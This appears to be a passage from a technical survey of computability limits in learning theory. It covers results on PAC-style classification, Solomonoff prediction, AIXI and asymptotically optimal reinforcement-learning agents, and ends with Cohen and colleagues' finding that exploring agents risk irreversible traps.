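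| Negative, no bound | computable with two successive limits | computable with two successive limits |

"Computable in the limit" means that an algorithm produces a sequence of answers that converges to a correct one, without ever indicating that any part of the answer is final. "Computable with guessing" means that an algorithm can start from a guess and will eventually detect if the guess is wrong. Brattka and Chirache prove that guessing at random is not enough here, since no probabilistic algorithm solves this case.

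Negative information is more useful than positive information when the learner is allowed any output. If the VC dimension is at most d, then every set of d + 1 objects has a labelling that never occurs, and an algorithm can find one by waiting until the list of excluded patterns rules it out. These are the missing labellings that the definition of effective VC dimension requires, and a learner can be built from them. With positive information alone, a labelling that has not appeared yet might still appear later.

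Brattka and Chirache also strengthen Sterkenburg's result. They construct a closed class of VC dimension 1, with a computable list of positive information, for which every learner is powerful enough to compute a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. No algorithm can compute such an extension, so every learner for this class is uncomputable. Ryabko's memorising predictor, by contrast, is a trivial algorithm, and only the number of examples it needs is uncomputable.

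Brattka and Chirache cite Soloveichik's work as an early result on computable PAC learning. Sterkenburg also cites Soloveichik, but neither paper cites Ryabko. Delle Rose and colleagues cite neither Soloveichik nor Ryabko.

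## Universal predictors and universal agents

In Ryabko's setting, every object comes from the same distribution, and the learner's guesses don't affect which objects come next. Two harder tasks drop these conditions. In sequence prediction, each symbol can depend on all the earlier ones. When an agent acts in an environment, what it observes can also depend on its own actions. The table compares what learners can achieve in each task if some program generates the labels, the sequence or the environment.

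| Task | Uncomputable learner | Computable learner |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying independent examples | needs a number of examples linear in the target's program length | learns every target eventually, but with no computable bound on the number of examples |
| Predicting a sequence | makes no more errors in total than the sequence's program has bits | gets every symbol of some computable sequence wrong |
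| Acting in an environment | comes close to the best possible reward on average, for some ways of discounting future rewards | earns nothing in some computable environment where full reward is always available |

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence that a program can generate. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it through a universal Turing machine that receives coin flips as its program. Let ξ(x) (xi) be the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x. Coin flips produce a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

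ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next symbol a the probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Short programs have the most weight, but the predictor does not commit itself to one program as the shortest-program rule does.

Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable of the two symbols, and the shortest program for the sequence has K bits. This program contributes 2^(−K) to ξ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence, so ξ(x) never falls below 2^(−K). Each wrong guess at least halves ξ(x), because the predictor had assigned the actual next symbol a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is.

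If the source is random, even a predictor that knows its distribution μ makes errors. Let E be the expected number of errors of this informed predictor, and K the length of the shortest program for μ. According to Hutter, Solomonoff's predictor expects at most

2·ln 2·K + 2·√(E·ln 2·K)

errors more than that. For K = 1,000 and E = 1,000,000 this is about 54,000, or 5% of E. The symbols do not have to be independent.

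### A sequence that defeats the predictor

No algorithm can match this. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that works out the predictor's first guess, prints the opposite symbol, works out the next guess from that symbol, prints the opposite again, and so on. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. Philosophers associate this diagonal argument with Hilary Putnam. For example, if a predictor guesses the symbol that has come up more often so far, and 0 in a tie, the program prints 101010…

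It follows that Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, since otherwise it would make infinitely many errors on some computable sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this argument and also show that the predictions are computable in the limit. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits prints x. The total rises towards ξ(x), but the algorithm cannot compute the remaining gap.

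*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that the defeating sequence can be generated by a program only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor, since the program only has to run the predictor and reverse its guesses. A predictor that eventually stops making errors on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore contain about n bits. Guessing at random does not help much, because the program can estimate the probability of each guess and print the less likely symbol, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

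Slightly more than n bits are enough. Legg's construction stores a single number h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then finds the first of these that agrees with the sequence so far and predicts that program's next symbol. When k is small, some of the h programs may later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print infinite sequences reach k + 1 symbols, so the h programs are exactly those. Writing h takes about n + 2·log n bits.

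The direct proof of Ryabko's theorem gave the corresponding lower bound for classifiers, showing that a predictor with a computable bound for all targets of up to k bits must contain nearly k bits. Legg does not discuss classification, but the counting trick works there too. Let h be the number of programs of at most k bits that label every string of at least one length. A predictor that contains h can run all programs of at most k bits in parallel until it has found h such programs and their tables of labels. These include every labelling function of at most k bits, so h, which takes about k bits, can replace the built-in tables described earlier and give the same linear bound.

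A classifier needs these k bits only to have a computable bound. The memorising predictor has a short, fixed program and still learns every target eventually, because the same finitely many strings keep recurring. In a sequence, by contrast, every symbol follows a history that has never occurred before. Soloveichik's learner succeeds even on an infinite domain, but only because its examples come from a fixed distribution. A sequence can match a program for its first million symbols and then depart from it at any time.

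Legg also shows that we cannot prove that a particular program is one of these powerful predictors if n is large. If a formal system that proves only true statements of this kind could prove that some program p learns all sequences of complexity up to n, then a short program could search through all its proofs and print p. The search program needs only about log n bits to specify n, but p has complexity of about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of the formal system and the universal machine.

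The hard sequences take an extremely long time to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2^n steps for all large n. This predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one that fits the symbols seen so far. Any other computable time limit would work in place of 2^n.

Legg thanks Ryabko for discussions but does not cite Ryabko's theorem on classification. Both results are proved by simulating the learner and doing what it cannot handle, but this does not show that one came from the other.

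### Agents in computable environments

An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, here between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. Hutter's agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to this setting. At each step, AIXI considers every program q that would have produced the past observations and rewards in response to the past actions. It then takes the next action of the policy p that maximises

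Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))·V(p, q),

where the sum runs over these programs and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q up to some future step.

Hutter points out that no agent can have a bound like the one for Solomonoff's predictor. He later conjectured that AIXI would at least act optimally on average in the long run. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, as Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

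Lattimore and Hutter define long-run success by the gap, at each step, between the best value still possible and the value of the agent's policy. The value of a policy is its future reward, with later rewards weighted less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if the gap tends to zero in every one of them. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero in every one of them, which allows the agent to make serious mistakes forever, but more and more rarely.

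Part 2 of Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8 states that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. Given a computable policy with two possible actions, an environment can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy does not take and 0 for the one it does. This environment is computable because the policy is. The best value is always 1 and the policy's value is always 0, so the average gap between them is 1. They credit the idea to Legg's paper.

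They left open whether an algorithm with access to random bits could succeed as a policy, though they thought this unlikely. Legg's method for random predictors also applies here. The environment estimates how likely the policy is to take each action and rewards the less likely one, so the policy gets only about half of the available reward.

The other two parts of Theorem 8 apply to uncomputable policies as well. Part 1 says that no strongly optimal policy exists if the discount function is computable. To prove this, suppose that the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal deterministic policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", so it never discovers whether a long enough run would lead to a reward of 1 forever. The proof requires the policy to be deterministic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent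 in General Environments*, constructed a randomised agent that is strongly optimal in all computable probabilistic environments if its horizon is bounded. It explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

Part 3 gives the reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so at step t half the remaining weight lies at least t steps ahead. To explore properly, an agent would have to make each attempt last as long as it has already been running, and no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

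### An uncomputable agent that succeeds

Geometric discounting, where the reward at step k has weight γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1, does not have this problem, because the agent looks the same distance ahead at every step. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for this case. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its history. At each step k, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k, during which it acts at random for log k steps.

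The first environment on the list that fits eventually stays the same, because the true environment is on the list and always fits. Suppose this final model led to poor actions in a lasting share of steps. Infinitely many bursts would then start at such steps, and from some point on they would all be longer than the h steps that matter to the agent. With two actions, each of these bursts has a probability of about 2^(−h) of following the best policy for the true environment over those h steps. With probability 1, at least one will therefore do so and produce an observation that contradicts the model. So the final model must lead to good actions on average. The bursts take up a share of the agent's time that tends to zero.

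This agent is uncomputable because no algorithm can always find the first computable environment that fits. For a smaller class whose environments an algorithm can list, the agent needs only an algorithm and random bits. Deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards form such a class.

### Approximating AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the original definition, with an infinite horizon, is not even computable in the limit, at least for certain choices of the universal machine. One difficulty is that an algorithm can approximate the values of two actions without ever determining whether they are exactly equal. Another is that some programs stop producing observations, as if the environment had ended, and the original definition counts only rewards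 in futures that continue forever. AIXI would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 followed by zero reward forever over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment.

Leike and Hutter change the definition so that it counts rewards received before the end, and accept any policy whose value is always within ε of the best. This ε-optimal version is computable in the limit. However, an agent has to act at each step on the answer it has so far. If it stops the approximation after a fixed number of computation steps, its policy is computable, and Theorem 8 applies to it.

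A policy that is computable in the limit can even be weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike (2016) proves this in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* for all computable stochastic environments if the agent's horizon grows slowly enough, as it does under geometric discounting. The diagonal argument does not apply to such a policy, because the environment would need the policy's final answer at every step to reward the opposite action, and no algorithm can determine when an answer is final.

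### Recovering from mistakes

Ryabko also studied agents, where the main question was whether they can recover from bad actions. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for classes of environments in which a single policy reaches the best possible average reward. They call an environment *value-stable* if an agent that learns what the environment is after any k actions, even bad ones, can still catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. For every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best average reward in all of them.

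Slow recovery is not enough. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, but in some environments b gives 2 once the agent has played b more times in a row than it has played a altogether. An agent that never plays b for that long may miss the higher reward. If it keeps trying to reach that reward in an environment where b always gives 0, its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or less.

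Ryabko and Hutter (2008) show in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* that if recovery is possible but may be slow, some policy can still come arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, though it may fall behind between those times.

Computability plays almost no part in these results. The policies do not have to be algorithms, and Ryabko and Hutter mention computability only to argue that countable classes are large enough, since there are only countably many computable probability distributions. The diagonal argument shows why they must restrict the class. For every policy, computable or not, there is a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step, so no policy can learn the class of all sequences. The class of computable sequences is countable, and some policy learns it. The sequence that this policy always predicts wrongly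 can lie outside the class because the policy is uncomputable.

Asymptotic optimality does not account for actions that cannot be undone, because it compares a policy only with what is still possible. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that has entered a trap it cannot leave counts as optimal from then on.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that this is more than a flaw in the definition. They assume that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, and with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard this inability as a serious loss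 of capacity.

Unlimited computing power would not remove this danger, because the result also covers uncomputable agents. As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands control to the mentor less and less often, and in the limit it performs at least as well. A classifier does not need this protection, because a wrong guess does not change the next example.
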